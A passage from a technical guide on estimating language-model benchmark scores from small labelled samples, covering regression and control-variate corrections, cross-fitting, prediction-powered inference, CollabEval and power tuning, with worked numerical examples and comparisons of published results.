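The share of reference models that solved each item is a prediction that exists before the sample is drawn, so it meets the second condition. It is crude, though, because it is the same for every new model. An evaluator could make a more accurate prediction by learning from the labelled items which reference models the target model resembles, but a predictor fitted on the sample is no longer independent of it. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) describes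 the same difficulty in government surveys, where a predictor that is both accurate and independent of the sample is rarely available.

Suppose the evaluator fits a line, predicting each outcome as a + bx, where x is the share of reference models that solved the item. Least squares picks the a and b that minimise Σ(y − a − bx)² over the labelled items. At the minimum the derivative with respect to a is zero, which means that

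Σ (y − a − bx) = 0

The errors on the sample add up to zero whatever the draw, so the correction is always zero. In this case little goes wrong, because the line already contains a correction. Its average over all items is

(sample mean) − b × (mean of x on the sample − mean of x on all items)

This is the control-variate method with the slope b as the weight. If x averages 60% overall and 66% on the sample, accuracy on the sample is 74%, and the slope is 0.9, the estimate is 74 − 0.9 × 6 = 68.6%. Survey statisticians call this the regression estimator. The line-fitting method in the previous section is also a regression estimator if the labelled items are drawn at random.

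It does have a small bias, because the slope depends on the draw. A benchmark of three items makes this visible. None, half and all of the reference models solved items 1, 2 and 3, and the target model fails item 1 and solves the other two. Its true accuracy is 66.7%, and there are three possible samples of two items:

| Labelled items | Sample mean | Line fitted on the two labels | Fixed predictions (0, 0.5, 1), corrected |
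|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average | 66.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The fitted line is 16.7 points too high on average, while the corrected estimate with fixed predictions is exactly right on average.

For a simple line, this bias becomes unimportant as the sample grows because, as Chaganty and colleagues point out, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only to 1/√n. With 100 labels and a true relationship that departs from a straight line by at most 10 points, the bias is at most about 0.1 points.

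Flexible predictors are riskier. Zhang and colleagues fit a ridge regression with one weight for each reference model, and they had more than 60 reference models but usually only 50 labelled items. Without the ridge penalty, such a regression could reproduce every labelled outcome exactly, which would be the earlier mistake of overwriting predictions with outcomes. An and colleagues give the general formula, which for a simple random sample is

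bias = −(1/n) Σ (covariance between item i's selection and item i's prediction)

with the sum over all N items. The bias is zero if selecting an item has no effect on its own prediction, and it grows with the pull that an item's label has on the fit. An overfitted predictor also has errors on the sample that are too small, which makes the error bars too narrow.

Zhang and colleagues call their estimator consistent, meaning it gets arbitrarily close to the true score as the sample grows. This is a weaker guarantee than unbiasedness at every sample size, and An and colleagues show that even consistency can fail if the learner is too flexible. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the estimator still beat the random sample on most benchmarks ("Target models unlike the reference models").

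### Splitting the labels

The simplest remedy is to use some labels for fitting and the others for correcting. An evaluator with 100 labels could fit the predictor on a random 50 and measure its error on the other 50. Once the first 50 are chosen and the predictor is fitted, the predictor is fixed and the second 50 are a random sample of the remaining 9,950 items. The earlier proof therefore applies to those 9,950 items, and the outcomes of the first 50 are already known. The drawback is that each step uses only half the labels.

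Cross-fitting lets every label do both. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this version:

1. Divide the labelled items at random into equal groups, called folds, for example ten folds of ten items.
2. For each fold, fit a predictor on the labels in the other nine.
3. Predict each labelled item with the predictor that did not see its label.
4. Predict each unlabelled item with the average of all ten predictors.
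5. Compute the corrected estimate from these predictions.

This removes the bias on a fixed benchmark. Each fold's predictor is fitted on 90 labelled items. The fold's ten held-out items are a random draw from the other 9,910 items, and the 9,900 unlabelled items are the rest. Over repeated draws, the predictor therefore has the same average on both groups, so in the table's third arrangement the difference between the two mean predictions averages zero. The estimate then has the same average as the sample mean, which is unbiased.

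Any choice that depends on the outcomes has to be made inside the folds. If an evaluator tries five kinds of predictor, keeps the one with the smallest errors on all 100 labels and then cross-fits it, the held-out labels have influenced the predictions.

In Zrnic and Candès's simulations, cross-fitting gave narrower and more stable intervals than a version of prediction-powered inference that sets aside part of the labels for training. When the features carried no information about the outcome, the plain sample mean did better than both.

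Survey statisticians have similar methods. An and colleagues put unlabelled items into the folds too and correct each fold separately, which makes the estimate exactly unbiased with any learner. If the folds contain different shares of labelled items, the correction for each fold has to use that fold's share as the selection probability, or the estimate will have a small bias. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, repeatedly split the sample at random and average the estimates from each split, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary split.

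### CollabEval

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies cross-fitting to records of earlier models' results. It arranges the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. The rows of the reference models ("anchor models") are mostly full, but a target model's row has entries only for the labelled items. The method fills in the missing scores and then corrects the result.

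Filling in the blanks relies on the table being approximately low-rank. In a table of rank 1, every score is the product of a number for the model and a number for the item. A table of rank 16 is a sum of 16 such products, so it can represent a model that resembles one reference model on mathematics and another on creative writing. The procedure starts by filling each blank with the average of its row. It then finds the rank-1 table closest to the filled one, copies that table's values into the blanks, and repeats this with ranks 2, 4 and 8, then four times with rank 16.

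To cross-fit, the researchers divide the labelled items into ten folds. They hide the target models' scores on one fold, complete the table and record the predictions for the hidden scores, then repeat this for the other folds. For each unlabelled item, they average the predictions from the ten completed tables. They then use these predictions in the corrected estimate, with a weight λ that they estimate from the data to minimise the variance. Estimating the weight from the same labels reintroduces a bias of order 1/n, as with the fitted slope.

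Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks, drawing 10,000 resamples of the items from each. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. When only a small share of the items was labelled, the intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from a plain random sample, and more than 30% narrower on the best benchmark. On average, the method needed 45% of the labels to reach the precision that the plain mean reached with 60%.

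With half the items labelled, the gains were smaller. The table shows how much narrower the intervals were than those of the plain sample mean, for three ways of filling in the blanks:

| Benchmark | Target models | Reference models | Low-rank table | Neural network | Item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 17 newest | 204 older | 11.5% | 9.5% | not applicable |
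| MMLU (multiple choice) | 6 | 102 | 10.6% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Attributed QA (answers with evidence) | 1 or 2 of 21 at a time | the others | 17.3% | 19.1% | not applicable |
| WMT24++ (translation into 55 languages) | 2 of 15 at a time | the others | 12.9% | 12.6% | not applicable |
| SWE-bench (repairing software) | 1 or 2 of 12 at a time | the others | 10.5% | 11.2% | 5.9% |

Item response theory, which requires right-or-wrong scores, gave almost no improvement on MMLU. It assigns each model a single ability, so it cannot represent a model that is strong in law and weak in physics. Adding ranks to the table helped because it allows for such differences, though it helped less than one might expect. Averaged over the five benchmarks, a rank-1 table narrowed the intervals by 7.6% and a rank-32 table by 13.0%. On SWE-bench, which had few reference models to learn from, the narrowing ranged only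 from 9.3% to 10.8%. The number of folds made no noticeable difference.

The choice of reference models affected the gains but not the coverage of the intervals, as the theory predicts. Randomly chosen reference models worked best and the lowest-scoring ones worst, though even these helped. Using the average of the reference models as the prediction, without completing the table, gave larger errors than CollabEval. Completing the table without correcting it sometimes gave larger errors than ignoring the other models.

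The gains were largest when evaluators had labelled about 10–20% of the items. On MMLU that is 1,400 to 2,800 labels, so the results are weak evidence about the gains from only 100 labels.

The gains from the predictions faded as the labelled share grew, partly because Fisch and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy, which remains uncertain even when every item is labelled. With half the items labelled, this remaining uncertainty accounts for half of the plain mean's variance, and predictions for the unlabelled items cannot reduce it. An interval that is 10.6% narrower corresponds to about 20% less variance, which is 40% of the half that predictions can reduce. For the full-benchmark score, that reducible half is the only variance, so the same predictions would narrow the interval by about 22%.

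### Estimating the difference between two models

CollabEval estimates the gap between two models by subtracting one corrected estimate from the other. Suppose a second model, B, solves 77 of the same 100 items, and its predictions average 67% on the sample and 62% overall. Its corrected estimate is 62 + (77 − 67) = 72%, 4 points ahead of the first model's 68%. B's lead in the raw scores is 3 points. The sample was 6 points too easy for the first model and 5 points too easy for B, according to the predictions. Most of that advantage had already cancelled in the raw comparison because both models answered the same items.

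Using the same items for both models is called paired sampling. It made no difference to estimates of a single model's score, but it helped a great deal in comparisons of two target models. With paired samples, the corrected estimate's intervals were on average more than 30% narrower than those from two separate random samples without predictions. Part of that gain comes from the pairing alone, which needs no extra labels, and the rest comes from the correction. Because the two models' errors are related, the best weights for estimating the difference between their scores can differ from the best weights for estimating each score, so Fisch and colleagues calculate the weights jointly.

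Comparing the target model with a reference model is simpler. The reference model's outcomes are recorded for every item, so each label for the target model can be paired with the reference model's outcome on the same item. If the comparison concerns only this benchmark, the reference model's score is known exactly, and all the uncertainty comes from estimating the target model's score.

Each model also needs its own correction. Mozer shows the problem with pooling the errors of two groups and applying one average correction to both. Suppose the predictions are 10 points too low for a new model and exactly right for an old one. A pooled correction adds about 5 points to each, so the estimated gap between them stays 10 points too small however many items are labelled. The same mistake can occur within one model's results. If the predictions are too low on mathematics and too high on history,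 correcting both subject scores by the benchmark-wide average error leaves both biased, even though the overall score is unbiased.

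## How much precision the correction gains

If the predictions are weak, making the full correction adds more noise than it removes. A weight λ on the predictions lets the evaluator make only part of it:

weighted estimate = sample mean + λ × (mean prediction on all items − mean prediction on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the corrected estimate, and λ = 0 gives the plain sample mean. In the running example, the predictions average 60% on all items and 66% on the sample, so λ = 0.8 gives 74 − 0.8 × 6 = 69.2%, compared with a true accuracy of 70%. The estimate is unbiased for any λ the evaluator chooses before drawing the sample, because the difference in brackets averages zero over repeated draws.

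### The best weight

The mean prediction on all items is the same in every draw. The weighted estimate is therefore a constant plus the sample mean of the adjusted outcomes yᵢ − λpᵢ, and the variance formula for a simple random sample applies to those:

variance = (1 − n/N)/n × (S_y² − 2λC + λ²S_p²)

Here S_y and S_p are the standard deviations of the outcomes and the predictions across the benchmark, and C is their covariance, which is positive if the model tends to solve the items with higher predictions. The derivative of the last bracket with respect to λ is −2C + 2λS_p². Setting it to zero gives

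best λ = C / S_p² = ρ × S_y / S_p

lowest variance = (1 − n/N)/n × S_y² × (1 − ρ²)

The plain mean has the same variance without the factor 1 − ρ², so the predictions remove a share ρ² of it.

In the running example, the outcomes have a standard deviation of √0.21, or 0.458. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.344 and a correlation of 0.6 with the outcomes. The best λ is then 0.6 × 0.458 / 0.344 = 0.8, and the standard error falls from 4.56 points to 3.65.

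Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that the best λ is the slope of the line that best predicts the outcomes from the predictions. A slope of 0.8 means that when the predictions differ by 10 points between two groups of items, the success rates differ by about 8. The predictions then exaggerate the differences between items, and λ scales them down. Halving every prediction doubles the best λ and leaves the estimate unchanged, so the scale of the predictions matters no more than their overall level. Even swapping the columns, as in the previous section, doesn't change the estimate if λ can be negative. The correlation is then −0.6, the best λ is −0.8, and the estimate is 74 − 0.8 × (40 − 34) = 69.2% again.

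Missing the best λ raises the variance by (1 − n/N)/n × S_p² × (λ − best λ)². Because the miss enters as a square, small misses cost little and large ones cost a lot. These are the standard errors for 100 labels, in points:

| Weight | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (plain mean) | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.79 | 4.54 |
| λ = 1 | 3.71 | 5.12 |
| Best λ (0.80 and 0.27) | 3.65 | 4.47 |

With weak predictions and λ fixed at 1, the evaluator would have done better to ignore the predictions.

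Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, show that a fixed λ helps only if it lies between zero and twice the best λ. If predictions and outcomes vary about equally, λ = 1 helps only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 only when it is above 0.25. In the running example the predictions vary less than the outcomes, so the thresholds are lower, at 0.38 and 0.19. A fixed λ of 0.5 looks like a sensible, cautious choice because it gets most of the gain when ρ is 0.6 and does no damage when ρ is 0.2.

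### What a correlation is worth in labels

When the benchmark is much larger than the sample, n labels with predictions are as good as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without them. For 100 labels:

| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Effective sample size | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 104 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 119 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 156 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 | 56% |

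The gain depends on the square of the correlation ρ, so weakly correlated predictions add almost no precision. Chaganty and colleagues calculated that halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about 0.71.

On a benchmark of limited size the effective sample size m is a little smaller:

1/m = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N

With N = 10,000 the last row becomes 505 instead of 526. The benchmark's finite size matters more when the evaluator wants a narrow interval. In the running example, an error bar of ±3 points requires about 820 plain labels, or 540 with predictions at ρ = 0.6, which is a third fewer. An error bar of ±1 point requires about 4,470 plain labels, or 3,410 with predictions, which is a quarter fewer.

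### The ceiling for right-or-wrong outcomes

Suppose the target model sometimes gives different answers to the same question and solves item i with chance qᵢ. Even if every prediction equalled qᵢ exactly, nobody could tell from it whether the one recorded answer was right. A prediction of 70% is perfect for an item that the model solves seven times in ten, but the outcome is still 0 or 1. The variance of the outcomes therefore has two parts:

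θ(1 − θ) = variance of qᵢ across items + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

Predictions can account only for the variation between items, so the highest possible ρ² is that variation's share of the total variance. If the model's chances of answering each item correctly average 70% and have a standard deviation of 0.3, that share is 0.09 / 0.21, or about 0.43. The highest possible ρ is then 0.65, and 100 labels with perfect predictions of those chances would give the same precision as 175 labels without predictions.

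The largest possible gain depends heavily on how much the model's chance of solving an item varies across items. With the same 70% average and a standard deviation of 0.2, perfect predictions multiply the effective sample size by only 1.24. With a standard deviation of 0.4, where the model almost always solves most items and almost always fails most of the others, they multiply it by 4.2. If the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Miller's example, the factor is 1.5.

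If a model always gives the same answer to a given item, every qᵢ is 0 or 1 and this ceiling disappears. In practice, a similar ceiling remains because the predictor has limited information. If the target model solves 80% of the items with a particular pattern of right and wrong answers from the reference models, the best prediction for each of those items is 80%, and the actual outcomes vary around it. The limit from random answers does not apply to an automatic grader that reads the recorded answer, because that answer is the result of the random draw ("Automatic grades as the predictions").

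Chaganty and colleagues derived the same ceiling for human judgements, where the noise comes from judges disagreeing about the same answer. When judges rated whether answers to questions were correct, the variance between judges (0.14) was almost as large as the variance between answers (0.15), so even a perfect automatic metric could only have halved the number of judgements needed. When they rated the fluency of summaries, a perfect metric would have multiplied the effective sample size by 1.8. Judges agreed more when they corrected the summaries instead of rating them, which raised the ceiling above 3. Evaluators with noisy labels may therefore gain more from better grading instructions than from better predictions.

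### One benchmark or a wider population

For the full-benchmark score, the variances of the plain mean and the weighted estimate both include the finite-population factor 1 − n/N. The factor cancels in their ratio, so the weighted estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times the plain mean's, whether the evaluator labels 1% of the items or 90%.

For accuracy on the wider population, the uncertainty that remains even when every item is labelled adds S_y²/N to the variance, and the predictions can't reduce that. The total is

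variance = (1 − ρ²)(1/n − 1/N)S_y² + S_y²/N = (S_y²/n) × [1 − (1 − n/N)ρ²]

The plain mean's variance for this target is S_y²/n, so the gain is now ρ² times the share of items without labels. When the labelled items are as numerous as the unlabelled ones, half the gain in variance is gone. With ρ = 0.6:

| Share of items labelled | Interval narrower, this benchmark | Interval narrower, wider population |
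|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% |

However, the correction saves the same number of labels for both targets, because extra plain labels couldn't remove the S_y²/N term either. With half of a 10,000-item benchmark labelled and ρ = 0.6, 5,000 labels with the correction give the same precision as about 6,100 without it.

The formula can also be used to work out ρ from published results. On MMLU and SWE-bench, the narrowing that Fisch and colleagues measured with half the items labelled corresponds to a correlation of about 0.63. The running example's 0.6 is therefore realistic for right-or-wrong benchmarks, at least when the reference models resemble the target and there are plenty of labels to learn from ("Target models unlike the reference models" has results for harder cases).

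The best λ is the same for both targets, but it depends on how the evaluator writes the estimate. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, give it as

λ = C / [(1 + n/u) × S_p²]

where u is the number of unlabelled items. The extra factor offsets the larger adjustment that comes from using only the unlabelled items' predictions. Using this λ with the mean over all items makes the adjustment too small. With half the items labelled and ρ = 0.6, λ would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the variance would be 73% of the plain mean's instead of 64%.

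The opposite mistake is worse. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) give a formula for when the estimate with λ = 1 has lower variance than the plain mean if it uses only the unlabelled items' predictions. In the running example, the correlation needed rises from 0.38 with few labels to 0.75 when half the items have labels. With half the items labelled and ρ = 0.6, the estimate's variance for the full-benchmark score would be 45% higher than the plain mean's. Song and colleagues note that the choice between the two forms stops mattering in large samples once each uses its own best λ.

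An evaluator who takes a variance formula from a paper needs to check the target first. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, gives one for planning studies of a wider population:

variance = S_y²/n + λ²S_p²(1/n + 1/u) − 2λC/n

Used for a single benchmark, it would make the error bar too wide, and much too wide if the sample is a large part of the benchmark. The main formulas divide as follows:

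| Source | Target | Treatment of the other items |
|---|---|---|
| Saldías and colleagues | One test set | Includes the finite-population factor |
| Ashouritaklimi and colleagues | One test set | Samples without replacement, possibly with unequal chances |
| Chaganty and colleagues | One set of answers | Samples with replacement, so there is no finite-population factor |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues (PPI++) | Wider population | Separate unlabelled items |
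| *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* | Wider population | Separate unlabelled items |
| Fisch and colleagues | Wider population | Labelled items are part of the pool |
| *No Free Lunch* | Wider population | Unlimited unlabelled items, so the two targets have the same variance |

Mozer gives formulas for both targets with λ = 1, but the one for a wider population with the labelled items inside the pool contains a mistake. It divides the variance of the predictions by N, where it should divide the variance of the outcomes by N. This is clear when the evaluator labels every item, because the estimate is then the plain mean of N outcomes, and its variance can't depend on the predictions.

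### Estimating the weight from few labels

The evaluator can calculate S_p from the predictions alone, but the covariance C also depends on outcomes nobody has seen yet. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate C from the labelled items and use the estimate in their formula for λ, a step they call power tuning. They tested it on simulated data with 10,000 unlabelled items, where each prediction was the true outcome plus random noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2 times that of the outcomes, giving correlations between prediction and outcome of 0.995, 0.71 and 0.45.

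In the middle case, the prediction errors vary as much as the outcomes, so λ = 1 gives no gain. Power tuning finds a λ near 0.5, which halves the variance. In the simulation, it clearly beat both the plain mean and λ = 1. With little noise it did about as well as λ = 1, and with a lot of noise it did about as well as the plain mean. The paper proves that power tuning is never worse than the plain mean in large samples.

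With few labels it can be worse, because the same small sample has to supply both the mean and λ. *No Free Lunch* calculates the cost. If outcomes and predictions follow a normal distribution and there are many unlabelled items, the variance relative to the plain mean is

1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)

The last term comes from having to estimate λ. With ρ = 0.6, it raises the ratio only from 0.64 to 0.65 with 100 labels, but to 0.71 with 20. With ρ = 0.2 and 20 labels, the ratio is 1.01, slightly worse than using no predictions. The correction improves precision only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100.

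Real data can require more labels than this rule gives. The paper also includes a test on a dataset of protein-structure predictions with a correlation of 0.81. The rule gives a break-even point of 4 labels, but power tuning needed about 10.

Estimating λ also introduces a small bias, like that of the fitted line in the previous section. When the predictions are themselves 0 or 1, the formula in *No Free Lunch* simplifies to

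bias = (2q − 1) × (best λ) / n

where q is the share of predictions equal to 1. Suppose 60% of them are and ρ is 0.6. The best λ is 0.56, and the bias is about 0.1 points with 100 labels and 0.6 points with 20. The standard errors are about 4 and 9 points, so the unstable weight is a bigger problem than the bias.

Cross-fitting λ on two halves of the labels removes the bias, but each λ then comes from half as many labels. With ρ = 0.6 and 20 labels, the variance ratio under the normal formula rises from 0.71 to 0.79, which outweighs the benefit of removing a half-point bias. In the protein tests too, not splitting tended to give lower mean squared error. The main reason to split is that the usual error bars are too narrow without it ("Confidence intervals and when they can be trusted").

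Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, prove that cross-fitting a whole predictor also gives an exactly unbiased estimate for a wider population. They tested the method on a trial that paid people $1,000 a month, using a language model to predict each participant's outcomes. With 10% of participants labelled, the model's raw predictions reduced the variance of fourteen estimated effects by 8.5% to 42.7%. Combining the predictions with background data, and fitting the combination on the labels, raised the reductions to between 15.3% and 45.6%. Fitting the predictor to minimise the estimate's variance directly did no better than fitting it to minimise prediction errors.

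### Shrinking the weight

Eyre and Madras looked at the problem with very few labels. Since λ is a regression slope, they borrowed a standard remedy for unstable slopes, ridge regression, which adds a penalty α to the denominator:

λ = (estimated covariance) / (variance of predictions + α)

This always pulls λ towards zero. They choose α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts labels held out from the fit. Their second method replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve, which suits right-or-wrong outcomes better because it stays between 0 and 1.

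In the running example with 20 labels and ρ = 0.2, a penalty of 0.03 lowers the variance ratio given by the normal formula from 1.01 to just under 1. With 100 labels and ρ = 0.6, the same penalty raises the ratio, because λ is already stable and the penalty moves it away from its best value. The evaluator therefore has to choose the penalty from the data or reduce it as labels accumulate.

Eyre and Madras tested the methods on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, which people had labelled as refusals or not. They estimated the refusal rate from a small labelled sample and 1,000 automatic predictions, with 350 random draws at each sample size. On the pooled data, every method that used predictions beat the plain mean. At the smallest sample sizes, the two new methods had an average error more than a quarter lower than that of the plain mean.

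The results varied a lot between language models. For some, power tuning cut the plain mean's error by about 30%, and the new methods did about the same. For others, power tuning increased the error by up to 20%, while the ridge and curve methods still reduced it by about 10%. The gains over the plain mean were largest with around 20 labels. With more labels, the ridge method's results approached those of power tuning. The curve method could do worse than the plain mean when the labelled sample was nearly as large as the unlabelled one, until the researchers multiplied its predictions by 1/(1 + n/u).

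They attribute the failures to predictions that vary too little. In the examples they compared, the predictions varied twice as much where power tuning succeeded as where it failed. But their formula for the loss of precision from an unstable λ contains a term in the average prediction that should cancel, because the same λ multiplies both mean predictions. Low variation also can't be the whole cause, since halving every prediction lowers their variance but leaves the power-tuned estimate unchanged. A more likely cause is that the predictions were 0 or 1 and one value was rare. If an automatic check flags 5% of answers as refusals, a sample of 20 contains one flagged answer on average, and the estimate of λ depends almost entirely on that answer.

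According to Eyre and Madras, the software for power tuning limits λ to the range from 0 to 1 and divides the covariance by n instead of n − 1, and both often make λ smaller, as the ridge penalty does. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the limits aren't necessary for estimating a mean. The lower limit prevents a small sample from producing a negative λ by chance, but it also discards predictions that are truly negatively correlated with the labels.

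With very few labels, an evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing λ in advance, which introduces no bias. By the normal formula, fixing λ at 0.5 in the running example gives more precision than estimating it up to about 28 labels if ρ is 0.6, and up to about 35 if ρ is 0.2.

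## Target models unlike the reference models

The corrected estimate is unbiased for any target model, because the proof depends only on the random draw. Its precision depends on how well the predictions, which come from older models, match the target model's results. In the running example, a correlation ρ of 0.6 makes 100 labels as good as 156 without the predictions. If a new model solves many items that all the older models failed, ρ might fall to 0.3, and 100 labels would then be only as good as 110.

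Prediction-only estimates have no such floor, since nothing in them corrects a prediction that is wrong for the new model.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of estimate on 19 benchmarks, using item-by-item results for 83 to 448 models per benchmark (their introduction gives the minimum as 84). The benchmarks covered mathematics, law, medicine, general knowledge and language understanding, and included ImageNet, a set of 50,000 images to classify. The smallest had 277 items. Each method estimated a target model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from that model's outcomes on 50 items.

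The researchers chose the models in two ways. In the "similar" test, a random 75% of the models were reference models and the other 25% were targets. In the "stronger" test, the reference models were the less accurate half and the targets were the top 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table shows the average error in points over all 19 benchmarks:

| Method | Similar targets, 50 labels | Similar, 200 labels | Stronger targets, 50 labels | Stronger, 200 labels |
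|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Corrected estimate (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression with most item weights forced to zero (lasso) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Items and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
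| Low-rank table completion | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Regression on anchor points | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* blend | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

When the targets resembled the reference models, a regression on 50 random items did better than nearly all the methods for choosing items carefully. Searching 10,000 random sets for the best one lowered the regression's error only from 2.9 points to 2.7.

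When the targets were stronger, the same regression had three times the error of the plain sample mean. Increasing the number of labels from 50 to 200 more than halved the sample mean's error, but reduced the regression's error only from 13.6 points to 11.1. The corrected estimate was the only method with a lower average error than the sample mean, and it had a lower error on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

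However, it reduced the sample mean's error by only 12.6% for stronger targets, compared with 30.4% for similar ones. By the formulas in the previous section, those reductions correspond to correlations of about 0.49 and 0.72, respectively. On a large benchmark, they would make 50 labels as good as about 65 and 103 labels with the sample mean.

### Why the regression fails and the corrected estimate does not

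The regression on a random sample is fitted to the reference models' scores on the 50 items and on the full benchmark. Suppose the reference models average 50%, and the fitted line raises the predicted score by two points for every three points a model gains on the sample. A slope below 1 makes sense for these models, because the ones with the highest sample scores were partly lucky. A new model whose true accuracy is 80% will score about 80% on the sample, and the line predicts 50 + (2/3) × 30 = 70%. This is too low because the new model's high score was not luck, and the regression included no reference model that accurate.

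Results on ImageNet fit this explanation. When the reference models covered the full range of accuracy, the regression's error was less than half the sample mean's. When Zhang and colleagues used only reference models below 80% accuracy, the regression still beat the sample mean for target models below 80%, but it did much worse for those above.

The corrected estimate fits a separate regression for each target model. The regression is trained on the labelled items and predicts the target's outcome on an item from the reference models' outcomes on the same item. The labelled items are a random draw from the benchmark, so the remaining items resemble them however unusual the target model is. If the reference models' outcomes don't help predict the target's, a well-penalised regression gives them weights near zero, so its predictions are almost constant and the estimate is close to the plain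 sample mean.

### Measuring how similar two models are

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the errors really followed the resemblance between models. Two models can agree on many items just because both are accurate, so their measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on an item when both solve it or both fail it. Suppose the target solves 70% of items and a reference model solves 60%. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of items. If they actually agree on 78%, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52. The researchers averaged this similarity over all the reference models.

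The numerator of the similarity measure is twice the covariance between the two models' outcomes, and when the models are equally accurate, the measure equals their correlation, ρ. Weak reference models are of limited use for predicting a strong target's outcomes. Even if the target solves every item that the 60% model solves, the correlation between their outcomes is at most 0.80 when the target scores 70% and 0.41 when it scores 90%. Used alone as the prediction, the 60% model's record could therefore remove at most 64% of the variance for the 70% target and 17% for the 90% target. Several records together can do better, for example by showing which items every reference model failed.

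Scores near 0 or 100% are easier to estimate, so Zhang and colleagues divided each error by √(θ(1 − θ)) before comparing it with similarity. Nearly every method had larger errors on targets less similar to the reference models. For the regression on a random sample, the correlation between error and similarity was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. The corrected estimate showed the same pattern, but the plain sample mean did not. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* found a related weakness in fixed sets of items chosen from old models' results. Those sets work only if new models succeed and fail on mostly the same items as the old ones, so the paper proposes choosing items separately for each target.

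### Is it better to buy twice as many labels?

Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain sample mean beats every other method if it gets twice as many labels, even when the targets are similar to the reference models, but their averages don't support this. On similar targets, the sample mean with 100 labels had an error of 3.3 points. With 50 labels, three other methods had lower errors (2.7, 2.9 and 3.0) and two, including the corrected estimate, tied with it. When the sample mean had 200 labels and the other methods had 100, one method was slightly better than the sample mean and three tied with it.

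The claim is true for stronger targets, where the sample mean had an error of 3.1 points with 100 labels and the corrected estimate had an error of 4.0 points with 50. The paper's practical advice therefore holds for new and better models, and an evaluator who would have to pay for the reference records may do better to spend the money on extra labels. If the records are free, the evaluator can apply the correction to the larger sample too.

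The corrected estimate's advantage also shrank as the sample grew. With 200 labels, its error was 12.4% lower than the sample mean's for similar targets but only 2.3% lower for stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger share of items labelled, but the formula they cite is for accuracy on a wider population. They measured errors against the full-benchmark score, for which the percentage gain should not depend on the share labelled. The fitted regression is a more likely cause. On seven of the benchmarks it had 336 weights in the similar test and 224 in the stronger one, and regressions with a weak penalty tend to be least stable when there are about as many examples as weights. If the regression is the cause, averaging the reference models or using a stronger penalty could recover some of the gain.

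### How a test can flatter a method

The results above include the labelled items in the score being estimated. Krumdick and colleagues point out that any method tested this way becomes perfect once it has seen every item, even if its predictions are poor. On the 277-item benchmark, 200 labels cover 72% of the items, so a method whose predictions are 10 points too low on the other 77 would underestimate the full score by only 2.8 points.

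This isn't a flaw for an evaluator who wants only the full-benchmark score, since the labelled outcomes are part of that score. But it hides how well the predictions would work with fewer labels or on a larger benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues therefore set aside 128 items from each task and withheld the target models' outcomes on them from the method. They had results from 65 models on 109,564 items in 163 tasks, and split the models at random 20 times into 55 reference models and 10 targets. The error of under 7 points after 16 items, mentioned earlier, comes from this stricter test, on tasks from which the method had seen none of the target's outcomes.

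The stricter test has its own drawback, because 128 items are also a small sample. If a model would solve 70% of an unlimited supply of similar items, its score on 128 of them would differ from 70% by about 3 points on average. Even a method that estimated the 70% exactly would appear to be wrong by that much.

Randomly splitting the models into reference and target sets can also make a method look better than it is. Krumdick and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models, most of them adapted from a few base models. A random split therefore puts close relatives on both sides, while a developer's new base model may have no close relatives in the records. Tests by Bowyer and colleagues suggested, however, that relatedness may matter less than strength.

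### An agent that keeps changing

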